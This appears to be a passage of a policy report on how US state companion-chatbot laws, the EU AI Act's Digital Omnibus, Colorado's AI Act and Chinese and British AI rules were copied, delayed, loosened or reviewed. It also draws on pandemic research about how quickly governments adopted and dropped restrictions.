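Learning and imitation are hard to tell apart because both lead a government to adopt what another already has. Shipan and Volden could not directly observe whether a smoking law had succeeded, so they measured the "opportunity to learn", meaning how widely other cities in the same state had adopted the policy. They justified this measure by noting that cities rarely repealed smoking laws and that later research found the laws effective. Chatbot laws are too new for either kind of evidence, so researchers who used the same measure could mistake the copying of an unevaluated law for learning.

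### The 2026 chatbot laws

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of 1 September. New York and California passed theirs in 2025, and the other ten followed in 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

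Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington were the first four states to pass these laws in 2026, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) noted that bills were advancing in both red and blue states.

#### What the states copied

The laws share a basic structure, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*. A few duties protect all users, typically disclosure that the chatbot is an AI and a procedure for users who mention self-harm. Further duties usually protect minors. The states also copied a number. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compared how often chatbots must remind users that they are talking to an AI:

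| Reminder required | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

All eleven laws use a three-hour interval for at least some users. The legislatures probably did not all choose it independently, since China chose two hours. They had almost no results to learn from. When Oregon passed its act in March 2026, New York's law, the earliest, had been in force for about four months and California's for about two. California will not receive its first counts of crisis referrals until after July 2027.

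The states also made their own changes. Washington requires providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states limit that rule to minors. Colorado and Georgia require providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Oregon requires providers to draw on clinical expertise in deciding what a chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. Comparing the outcomes could show officials which approach works best, which is not possible under a single national text like China's.

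#### Who supplied the text

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that several states, including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington, largely modelled their bills on California's, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. Technology companies had a large part in drafting many of the state bills, and NPR reports that some of the resulting laws exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots.

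Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with the Oregon act. All six were structured like Oregon's, but five exempted chatbots housed within another service, an exemption that could cover products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue, and some applied the rules on children only when a company knew, or was reasonably certain, that a user was a minor. Google publicly supported three of the bills and suggested changes to Hawaii's at a hearing.

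The similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove it. An official at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill and that Google had been consistent in what it asked of legislators. The group also objected to the bills' provisions on minors, arguing that Hawaii's could force companies to verify users' ages or collect too much data about them.

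Critics of the industry also supply model bills. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) reuses language from existing laws and bills where possible and is drafted to withstand constitutional challenges. It would treat chatbots as products, set liability standards and let a state attorney general write safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Legislators in Arizona and Vermont introduced bills based on it, but neither state was among the twelve in September. The version of a law that spreads fastest may be the one companies resist least, whether or not it protects users best.

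President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. That warning does not override state law, but a federal statute could, much as some state laws blocked stricter local smoking rules.

#### Passed quickly, in force slowly

Ten states passed laws within 323 days of California's enactment, but only Hawaii's was in force by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. WashU Law lists 1 January for Oregon and Washington, and 1 July for Idaho and Nebraska. Oregon's and Washington's rules will take effect 801 days after the Florida lawsuit of October 2024, compared with 631 days for China's. Nebraska's law takes effect more than fourteen months after enactment, whereas China's rules took effect after 96 days. Companies need time to prepare, but Nebraska's voting procedure did not require so long a delay, and Utah's mental-health chatbot law took effect within two months of enactment.

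The two earliest states, California and New York, have already legislated again. In September 2026 California required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. On 28 October New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen features it defines as "unsafe" when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The chatbot may not suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery or encourage secrecy.

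New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 422 days after the first. If the second law counts as a revision, that interval is shorter than the 562 days Ofcom took to amend its code on illegal content. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that the two states' approaches could become models for others in 2027, but that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. A ban on flattering children may be as hard to apply consistently as China's ban on "excessively catering to users".

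### How researchers measure diffusion

A list of adoption dates does not show whether one government influenced another. Researchers often use *event-history analysis*, which follows each government until it adopts the policy. Its central quantity is the *hazard*, the chance that a government adopts in a given period if it has not already done so:

h(t) = adoptions in period t ÷ governments without the policy at the start of t

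Studies of policy diffusion drop governments from the calculation once they have adopted a policy. At the start of 2026, 48 states had no companion chatbot law. Four had passed one by 20 April, when Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported Nebraska as the fourth. The count reached nine by June and ten by September.

| Period in 2026 | States without a law at the start | New laws | Hazard |
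|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 20 April | 48 | 4 | 8.3% |
| 21 April to June | 44 | 5 | 11.4% |
| June to 1 September | 39 | 1 | 2.6% |

The hazard probably fell in the summer because many legislatures had finished their sessions, and not because they had lost interest.

To test for influence between neighbours, researchers let the hazard depend on what the neighbours have done. A common equation is

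log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b × N

where N is 1 if a neighbour already has the policy and 0 if not. A positive b means that governments are more likely to adopt when a neighbour has done so.

Eight states share a land border with New York or California. Two of them, Oregon and Connecticut, had passed a chatbot law by September, so their hazard for the whole period was 2/8, or 25 per cent. For the other 40 states it was 8/40, or 20 per cent. The equation gives a = log(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 and a + b = log(0.25/0.75) = −1.10, so b is about 0.29.

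That seems to show a small neighbour effect, but Arizona's legislature also passed a bill, which the governor vetoed. If she had signed it, the hazard among the neighbours would have been 3/8 and b would have been about 0.88, triple the current estimate. The 2026 laws are therefore too few to show whether neighbours influence each other, whereas Shipan and Volden had hundreds of cities and 26 years of data. A serious study would also need to account for differences in wealth, population and politics.

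Many studies report a *hazard ratio* instead of b. A ratio of 2 means that one group is twice as likely as another to adopt at any given moment, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

### Were democracies slower in the pandemic?

The pandemic gave researchers far more data than any wave of state laws had. The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker recorded day by day when governments closed schools, banned gatherings and ordered people to stay at home. Many studies combine these measures into a *stringency index*, which runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (the strictest).

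#### Evidence of a delay

Researchers who studied the OECD's members, mostly rich democracies, early in the COVID-19 pandemic found that governments largely followed one another. Stronger democracies reacted later but were more sensitive to what other countries did. If this is right, an example from abroad may help a democracy make up some of the time it loses in deliberation.

Summan and Nandi (2021), in *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, measured how many days countries took to close schools, restrict international travel or impose a national lockdown between January and April 2020. Countries less democratic than the median acted an average of 15.5 days after their first case, compared with 18.5 days for more democratic countries. Counted from the tenth case, the averages were 8.6 and 10.0 days.

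These averages don't separate democracy from other differences between countries. High-income countries took 22 days to act after their first case and low-income countries about 9, a much larger gap than the one between political systems. Since many of the strongest democracies are also rich, wealth may explain some of the three-day difference. Timing probably mattered too. Countries in East Asia and the Pacific took almost 40 days, perhaps because many had their first cases before lockdowns were a familiar response.

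*Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) covers 173 countries until October 2021 and accounts for infections and vaccinations. Redlin found that democracies and countries with stronger institutions were slower to introduce restrictions and chose milder ones. But richer countries responded faster, the opposite of the pattern in Summan and Nandi's averages. The results appear to depend on how researchers define a response and what else they take into account.

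#### Evidence of no difference

The most thorough test found that regime type had almost no effect on how quickly governments acted. Political scientists measured how many days each of 186 countries took to adopt a measure after 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 outbreak an international emergency. They studied eight kinds of restriction and three kinds of economic support, and compared liberal democracies with weaker democracies and two types of autocracy. They also distinguished between mild and severe versions of a measure, so that a government would not appear decisive for issuing only a recommendation.

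Most of the hazard ratios were close to 1, with a few exceptions in each direction. Closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections, were quicker to impose one of the stricter levels of workplace closure. Liberal democracies were quicker to order the cancellation of public events. The researchers estimated 3,696 models with different definitions and controls, and reached the same overall conclusion.

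The researchers had expected democracies to hesitate over civil liberties, and they suggest that the crisis was severe enough to override the usual differences between political systems. In their simplest comparisons of economic stimulus packages, autocracies appeared significantly slower, but the effect disappeared after they adjusted for differences such as wealth and government effectiveness. This is a reason to distrust raw comparisons between regimes, although adjusting for government effectiveness could also hide part of democracy's effect if democracy itself makes governments more or less effective.

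Another analysis, which measured how steeply restrictions rose, found that countries with more collectivist cultures responded faster, but it found no significant effect of democracy or press freedom.

The wider literature also varies. Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023), in *COVID-19 and democracy*, closely examined 94 articles published by the end of March 2022. They concluded that democracy seemed to have a significant effect on some aspects of governments' responses, but the studies differed widely in methods and geographical scope.

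Democracies were probably about as fast as autocracies or slightly slower. Where researchers measured the gap in days, it was about three. Governments have taken months or years over chatbot rules, so hesitation built into democracy is unlikely to explain most of the delay.

Centralization may matter separately from democracy. Redlin cites a finding by Ferraresi and colleagues that, for the same number of cases, highly decentralized countries adopted less stringent measures. This finding is about how strict the rules were, not how soon they came, but it supports the idea that a centralized democracy and a federal one may respond quite differently to the same threat.

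### Tightening spread, but loosening did not

Most diffusion research is about how policies spread, but Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can study how governments abandon policies in the same way. The pandemic let researchers study both, because governments repeatedly tightened and relaxed restrictions.

Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, compared daily changes in the stringency of restrictions across OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. When a country's neighbours tightened their restrictions, it tended to tighten its own in the following days. When the neighbours relaxed theirs, there was no discernible effect. This difference was larger in countries with weaker institutions.

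In ECAEF's *Policy emulation and government intervention*, one of the three researchers reports that a rise of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in neighbours' restrictions influenced a government about twice as much as a rise of one standard deviation in its own country's deaths. Governments also copied the countries nearest to them rather than those that had contained the virus best. This looks more like imitation than learning, even though governments could see each other's infection and death figures every day.

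The summary suggests three reasons why loosening did not spread:

- Pandemic committees and prominent experts gained influence from the restrictions, and emergency spending created groups that benefited from it.
- Governments and the public overestimated the risk of lifting restrictions and underestimated the cost of keeping them. For example, many people at first assumed that remote lessons were an adequate substitute for school.
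- Leaders who had defended strict rules feared looking inconsistent or incompetent if they relaxed them.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. According to the summary, governments probably kept restrictions too strict for too long. In their abstract, Curini and colleagues say only that delays in repealing some policies might have been suboptimal. A government that did not follow its neighbours in relaxing restrictions might have had good reasons, such as fuller hospitals.

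The study also can't show whether autocracies loosen rules any better, since it covers only OECD countries. In a tentative analysis, the study of 186 countries found that political systems made no difference to how quickly governments withdrew measures, but many restrictions were still in force when its data ended in June 2021.

### How far this applies to chatbots

The pandemic showed that democracies can act fast when their leaders agree that a decision cannot wait. Governments set aside their usual procedures as deaths rose visibly from week to week. The sexualised images made with Grok created similar pressure on a smaller scale, because anyone could see them and the number grew daily. Indonesia and Malaysia, both democracies, blocked the service within about two weeks.

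Most harms from companion chatbots are harder to see than COVID cases because they emerge through individual tragedies, often months later, and the cause is usually disputed. NPR counted at least 75 American lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, but no government publishes a daily count of people whom chatbots have hurt. A democracy that closed its schools within three weeks of its first COVID case may still take two years to require chatbots to remind users to take breaks. The finding that political systems made little difference to the speed of COVID responses might also not hold for chatbot rules, because the pressure that may have hidden their differences in 2020 is mostly absent.

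The finding about imitation probably applies more strongly to AI, because governments copied their neighbours even when they had daily figures on the results, and they have no such figures for AI. The three-hour reminder, for example, spread to eleven states before anyone could have known whether three hours was a sensible interval.

The findings on loosening are harder to apply to chatbot laws. A government can often lift a curfew by order, whereas a state legislature usually needs a new statute to change a chatbot law. By then, companies may have built age checks and auditors may depend on the work. Those obstacles would make chatbot rules even harder to relax. However, large technology companies have a strong interest in weaker rules and the means to promote them in many states at once. Lenient provisions can therefore spread when states first pass their chatbot laws, as the exemptions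 for popular products did, without any state repealing anything.

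## Undoing or loosening a rule

Loosening a law takes a separate decision from adopting it, and if the third premise is right, centralized regulators make such decisions sooner. Recent cases from the EU, the United States, South Korea and China provide a rough test of this, although few concern chatbots.

### Six ways to undo a rule

Besides being repealed, suspended, postponed or narrowed, a law can expire under a *sunset clause*, which ends it on a set date unless legislators renew it. Officials can also stop enforcing a rule without changing its text.

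| Form | Who can bring it about | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The body that made the rule, or one above it | Yes, in a published act or order |
| Expiry | Nobody has to act; legislators must vote to prevent it | Yes, the date is in the text from the start |
| Postponement | The legislature, or a minister with an enabling power | Yes, in an amended text |
| Suspension by a court | Anyone the rule harms can ask; a judge decides | Yes, in a written ruling |
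| Narrowing | The body that made the rule | Yes, by comparing the old and new texts |
| Non-enforcement | The officials who enforce the rule | Only if they announce it |

Chinese courts cannot strike down a ministry's AI regulations, so a company or user there has to persuade officials to change them. In the United States, an outsider can force a decision by suing. Some democratic leaders can also act alone. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed 448 days earlier. That order dealt mainly with federal agencies and with what developers had to report, so it was not a behavioural rule.

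### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the EU's AI Act by postponing some duties, weakening one and adding a new ban. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to Agent Liability EU (2026), and it took effect 250 days later, on 27 July 2026. The AI Act itself had taken more than three years. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because the main duties on "high-risk" systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August.

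| Duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
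| Chatbots tell people that they are AI | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The main official reason for the delay, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first standard came out only in October 2026.

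Competitiveness was the other motive. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces the proposal to the Commission's campaign to cut regulatory burdens on companies, and quotes Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy in support. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus failed even on those terms. In her view, the Act's real faults are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and the changes are "more cosmetic than real". A delay can help when standards are missing, but it doesn't make an excessive rule less demanding.

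The Commission had proposed delaying the duties until six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but most of the standards were still in development in October 2026. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

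Some products will also remain exempt after the postponement ends. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This exemption also covers products launched during the extra 16 months. Companies that frequently replace their models will lose it sooner than those that leave a product unchanged.

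Most of the rules the EU postponed concern testing, documentation and supervision, and the Omnibus did less to loosen rules on AI behaviour. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the four-month deferral covers only machine-readable marks on content, not the duty on chatbots or the labelling of deepfakes. The new ban makes the rules on behaviour stricter. It covers dedicated "nudification" apps, as well as general image tools if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Images of adults are covered only if they expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, so many of the bikini pictures that users made with Grok would fall outside the ban.

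### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state law on AI in the United States on 17 May 2024. It required developers and users of AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to guard against discrimination. Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it and set up a group to propose changes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
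| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs the act, due to take effect on 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs a delay to 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court pauses enforcement |
| 1 May 2026 | Legislators introduce a replacement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement's duties begin |

The legislature passed the first delay in a special session. Legislators had failed to agree on substantive changes in the regular 2025 session, and the delay gave them another regular session to try, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). The House had first voted to delay the law until October 2026.

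Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the federal Justice Department joined on its side. They argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech by forcing on them a state "orthodoxy" about diversity. The court paused enforcement because xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked it to suspend deadlines while legislators considered a rewrite, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). It did not rule on the free speech argument. The pause also covered any replacement that legislators passed in the same session.

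Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law 13 days after the new bill was introduced. The bill passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law drops the duties to assess risks and run a programme for managing them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the outcome.

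The 2024 act therefore never took effect. Colorado knew of the complaints from the day of signing, but the parties spent most of the next two years reaching agreement. Once they agreed, the legislature voted in less than two weeks. Similarly, the EU signed the Omnibus 755 days after adopting the AI Act, but 524 of those days had passed before the Commission proposed anything.

### Suspension by a court

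A court can act much faster than a legislature. On 17 September 2024 California's governor signed a law, effective immediately, against materially deceptive AI-made content about elections. Christopher Kohls, who had published a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued the same day. On 2 October, 15 days after the signing, a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked nearly all of the law because it probably restricted too much protected speech, including satire. He left in place a disclosure requirement for audio-only messages, but later struck the law down in August 2025.

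No legislature or ministry in these cases reversed itself as quickly as the court blocked California's rule, and it took only one user's lawsuit. But the judge decided whether the law was constitutional, not whether it protected voters. California also went through the November 2024 election without the rule, which was a loss if the rule was a good one.

Courts do not always block a rule when a company asks. Minnesota banned AI nudification technology from 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Nearly three months after the law was signed, and three days before it took effect, xAI asked a court to block it. The court refused, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

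### Grace periods and lenient enforcement

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label realistic AI-made content. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), but the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious rights violations.

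Korea's approach differs from the European postponement because the duties already apply. A Korean company that ignores them is breaking the law, even if it pays no fine, and it knows fines could begin in January 2027. The government can use the year to find out which duties companies misunderstand. But a company that cares little about its reputation loses nothing by waiting.

Colorado's attorney general has been less precise. The office's draft rules for the new automated decision law and the state's chatbot act start on 1 January 2027, and in a cover letter the office promises to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the office later and gives businesses nothing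 concrete to plan around. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants a delay of at least twelve months, but it also suggests writing the leniency into the rules. That would help the public too, since people could see which violations the state intends to overlook.

### Chinese reversals

Some of China's best-known reversals have been in video games, which, like AI companions, raise worries about dependence and minors. On 22 December 2023 the games regulator published draft rules that would have banned daily login rewards and required limits on players' spending. Tencent's shares fell about 12 per cent that day, and those of its rival NetEase fell about a quarter. The regulator promised to study the concerns and, three days after publishing the draft, approved 105 new games. The draft disappeared from its website without an announcement on 23 January 2024, 32 days after publication.

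That was a quick retreat, but it was from a draft, so it doesn't count as a reversal, and neither does the narrowing of the companion measures. China does much of its loosening at the draft stage.

An earlier change did affect games already waiting for release. Chinese games need a licence, and the regulator published no new approvals between late July 2021 and 11 April 2022. It didn't announce the start or end of the freeze. Developers learned it was over when a list of 45 approved games appeared.

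Chinese officials have been equally quiet about easing AI filing requirements and ending local pilots. None of the Chinese cases here since 2021 is a published reversal of an adopted rule on games or AI.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless its supporters get it renewed. This seems well suited to AI, since the first version of a rule is often a guess. But legislators often renew expiring laws. When 16 provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that followed the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005, Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 permanent. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020.

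American states have tried the idea on government agencies. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and by 1981 there were 36. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas has kept its system since 1977. Its legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, but most of the agencies reviewed have survived, often with changes.

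A sunset clause can succeed even when legislators renew the law. When Utah's legislators extended their AI Policy Act in 2025, they also narrowed its disclosure duty, and the approaching expiry date may have helped prompt that revision. The Patriot Act and agency reviews are imperfect guides to chatbot rules, because security services and agencies have strong defenders and a break-reminder rule has fewer. Nobody has yet collected renewal rates for AI laws, and too few have expiry dates for a rate to be meaningful.

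Most Australian regulations expire automatically after about ten years unless the government remakes them. This clears out forgotten rules, but ten years is far too long for rules on chatbots. A one-year limit, though, would make legislators reconsider a rule before they had much evidence about it.

Expiry can also tighten a rule. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation of the new decision law before suing. When that provision expires, companies lose the protection unless legislators vote to restore it.

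### Do centralized regulators undo mistakes sooner?

The dates do not support the premise for AI rules:

| Rule | Adopted | First loosened | Days | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's election deepfake law | 17 September 2024 | 2 October 2024 | 15 | Court suspension |
| Utah's AI disclosure duty | March 2024 | March 2025 | About 380 | Narrowing |
| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | 28 August 2025 | 468 | Postponement |
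| EU's AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 | 755 | Postponement |
| China's four regulations on AI output | 2021 to 2025 | No published reversal | | Undated easing of enforcement |

China may have eased its filing process before the EU postponed anything, but this is impossible to check without dates. China may also have had fewer mistakes to reverse formally, because its regulations leave more to officials' discretion. The table also favours democracies because it includes only laws that were loosened, leaving out bad laws that nobody has managed to change.

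Legislators changed Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties before either had begun to apply, so these changes were not corrections of proven mistakes. The governments were responding to forecasts of high costs, which came largely from the companies that would pay them.

A government has to learn that a rule is failing before it can undo it. China's zero-COVID policy shows that a centralized government can wait a long time to drop a rule and then do so quickly. Through most of 2022 officials kept imposing mass testing and lockdowns, although the Omicron variant had made containment much harder. Protests broke out in several cities in late November, when infections were already spreading widely. On 7 December the central government dropped most of the restrictions. It reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in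 Seattle later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months, with wide uncertainty. A slower, announced exit would have given hospitals more time to prepare and older people more time to get vaccinated.

Regulators get weaker signals about chatbot rules than they do from infections or share prices. News of a falling share price reached China's games regulator within hours, but regulators get no signal when a teenager stops mentioning suicidal thoughts to a chatbot because it might alert a parent. Chinese officials also hear from subordinates who gain from reporting success, as they did in the local pilots. Journalists, lawsuits and opposition parties give democracies more ways to hear about such failures, but democracies can also share the bias towards companies. Businesses pressed for the changes in Brussels and Denver, while the people with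 reason to object were mainly future job applicants and borrowers who did not yet know that the rules would affect them.

### The cost of changing course

Companies that prepared for Colorado's first deadline had to adjust to a second date and then to a different law. Those that ignored the act saved money. Suppose that preparing for a new rule costs a company $200,000, and that being unprepared when it takes effect costs $300,000 in penalties and rushed work. Preparing is worthwhile if

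p × $300,000 > $200,000

where p is the chance that the rule starts on time. The company should prepare if p is above two-thirds. After two postponements it may put the chance at one half. The expected cost of waiting is then $150,000, so it waits. If most companies reason in the same way, few will be ready on the date, and legislators will have a good argument for postponing again.

Small companies probably suffer most from repeated changes, because large ones can keep lawyers on the subject permanently. In a 2016 study of other fields, Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis reported that American firms in sectors that depend heavily on government policy, such as defence and health care, invested and hired less when policy became more uncertain.

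Rule changes harm users in a different way. Under the new timetable, someone whom software rejected for a job in Colorado in July 2026 had no right to an explanation, which they would have had under the original one. A companion chatbot's users might lose a feature, regain it and lose it again as a rule changes, and have their conversations deleted along the way. These harms are smallest when a government announces a change early, gives its reasons and leaves alone the parts that already work.

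## Accountability and the designs that combine it with speed

Any government could change its chatbot rules faster if it stopped explaining them, hearing objections and defending them in court. For a behavioural rule, accountability has four parts:

- *Published reasons*: officials explain what problem the rule addresses and why they chose this answer.
- *A chance to object*: the people affected can comment while officials can still change the text.
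- *Independent review*: someone outside the rule-making body can set the rule aside.
- *A removable official*: voters, or people they elect, can dismiss whoever is responsible.

A government can have some of these without the others, and China does.

### What a Chinese departmental rule offers

The CAC's regulations on algorithms, generative AI and AI companions are all departmental rules (*guizhang*). They rank below statutes and the administrative regulations that the premier signs, as NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* explains. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the procedure for making departmental rules and revised it in 2017.

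The revision gave the public a better chance to object. Ministries must normally publish a draft with an explanation and take comments for at least 30 days, according to LexisNexis. They must also hold hearings on controversial rules, according to the legal scholar Jamie Horsley in The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018). But a ministry can keep a draft secret, and the 30-day minimum applies only "in general". The CAC gave the public exactly 30 days to comment on the companion rules, counting both the first day and the last.

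China does less well at publishing its reasons. Ministries do not have to publish the comments they receive or say how they used them, which Horsley found particularly disappointing. When the CAC dropped its plan to require a human to take over conversations with suicidal users, anyone could see the change, but the CAC did not have to say whose argument had persuaded it.

Independent review is weaker still. A company can sue over a fine or a suspension, but not over the rule behind it, because Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2017)* (2017) bars suits against regulations and other universally binding orders. When it sues, it can also ask the court to examine a lower-level document the decision relied on, such as a ministry notice, but Article 53 excludes departmental rules from that request. Judges could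 therefore scrutinise a notice on how to file an algorithm more closely than the national regulation that created the filing duty.

Judges have a little discretion over departmental rules. The Chinese text of Article 63 in the National People's Congress' bilingual *中华人民共和国行政诉讼法（2017修正）* (2017) has courts base their decisions on statutes and administrative regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules. The English translation blurs this distinction. Chinese lawyers generally take the Chinese wording to mean that a judge may disregard a departmental rule in a particular case if it conflicts with higher law, although the rule stays in force for everyone else.

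Anyone who thinks a rule conflicts with a higher law can also ask the State Council or the legislature's standing committee to review it. The State Council oversees the ministries, so its review is more supervision than independent review. Its *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017) make a rule void if a ministry does not follow the required procedure, or if one ministry acts alone on a matter that several share. The second provision helps explain why five bodies signed the companion rules. But Horsley doubted that a court would necessarily hear a complaint about a shortened comment period.

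Chinese officials can lose their jobs over a bad rule, but only their superiors can dismiss them. Ministries must follow the Party's line when they write rules, and they must report major economic and social rules to the Party committee at their own level.

### Whether China's AI rules protect the public

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Angela Zhang argues that this upward accountability leads agencies and courts to follow the leadership's current wishes when they enforce the law, because their superiors evaluate them. When leaders wanted the consumer internet to grow, agencies rarely challenged technology companies' mergers and kept penalties light. Between 2020 and 2022, when leaders wanted control, agencies alarmed investors by bringing high-profile cases faster than American and European regulators could.

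In her account, AI regulation is in a lenient phase. The 2023 rules on generative AI and several local AI laws offer the public "little protective value", but they signal to investors that the state backs the industry. Deleting a restriction from a draft can send the same signal. For two decades Chinese internet companies raised foreign money through a corporate structure that arguably evades limits on foreign ownership. A 2015 draft law would have restricted the structure, but the final 2019 law left the restriction out, and lawyers took this to mean that the structure was allowed. Chatbot companies could have read the CAC's deletions from its April 2023 draft the same way.

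Zhang fears that officials who take their cues from superiors will act decisively only once a harm is obvious to the top leadership, by which time it may be irreversible.

The companion rules, which came two years later, are a difficult case for Zhang's argument. They keep minors away from virtual partners and led large companies to withdraw features, so they plainly protect some children. Her phrase also fits some parts of the 2023 rules better than others, since she notes that those rules require a security assessment before launch. But the sudden disappearance of millions of user-made characters in July 2026 resembles the swings she describes.

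Other evidence suggests that Chinese officials listen to comments on their drafts. The CAC dropped its demand for true and accurate output in 2023 and rewrote most of the main provisions of its draft rules on AI companions in 2026. Horsley considers the process increasingly transparent and participatory, though she finds the Party's formal role in it disturbing. But officials may be listening mainly to companies. Most of the CAC's changes eased companies' duties, and because the comments are not published, outsiders cannot tell whether parents or psychiatrists asked for something different.

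### Britain's new powers over chatbots

An Ofcom code offers more on all four parts. Ofcom publishes a long explanation that answers people who responded to its consultation, either House of Parliament can reject the text, and courts can review it, as they can ministers' regulations. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the High Court to quash regulations that sort online services into categories under the Online Safety Act. It lost, but the judge warned that the ruling did not give Ofcom and the government a free hand to impede Wikipedia's work.

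Ofcom could not use a code to bring private chatbots under the Online Safety Act, so in early 2026 the government asked Parliament to let ministers do it by regulation. *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (England and Fox, 2026), a briefing from the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, describes two proposed powers. One would let ministers amend any provision of the Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI in serious crimes. The other would let them restrict children's access to any internet services or features they specify. The two bills proposing these powers became law at the end of April, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

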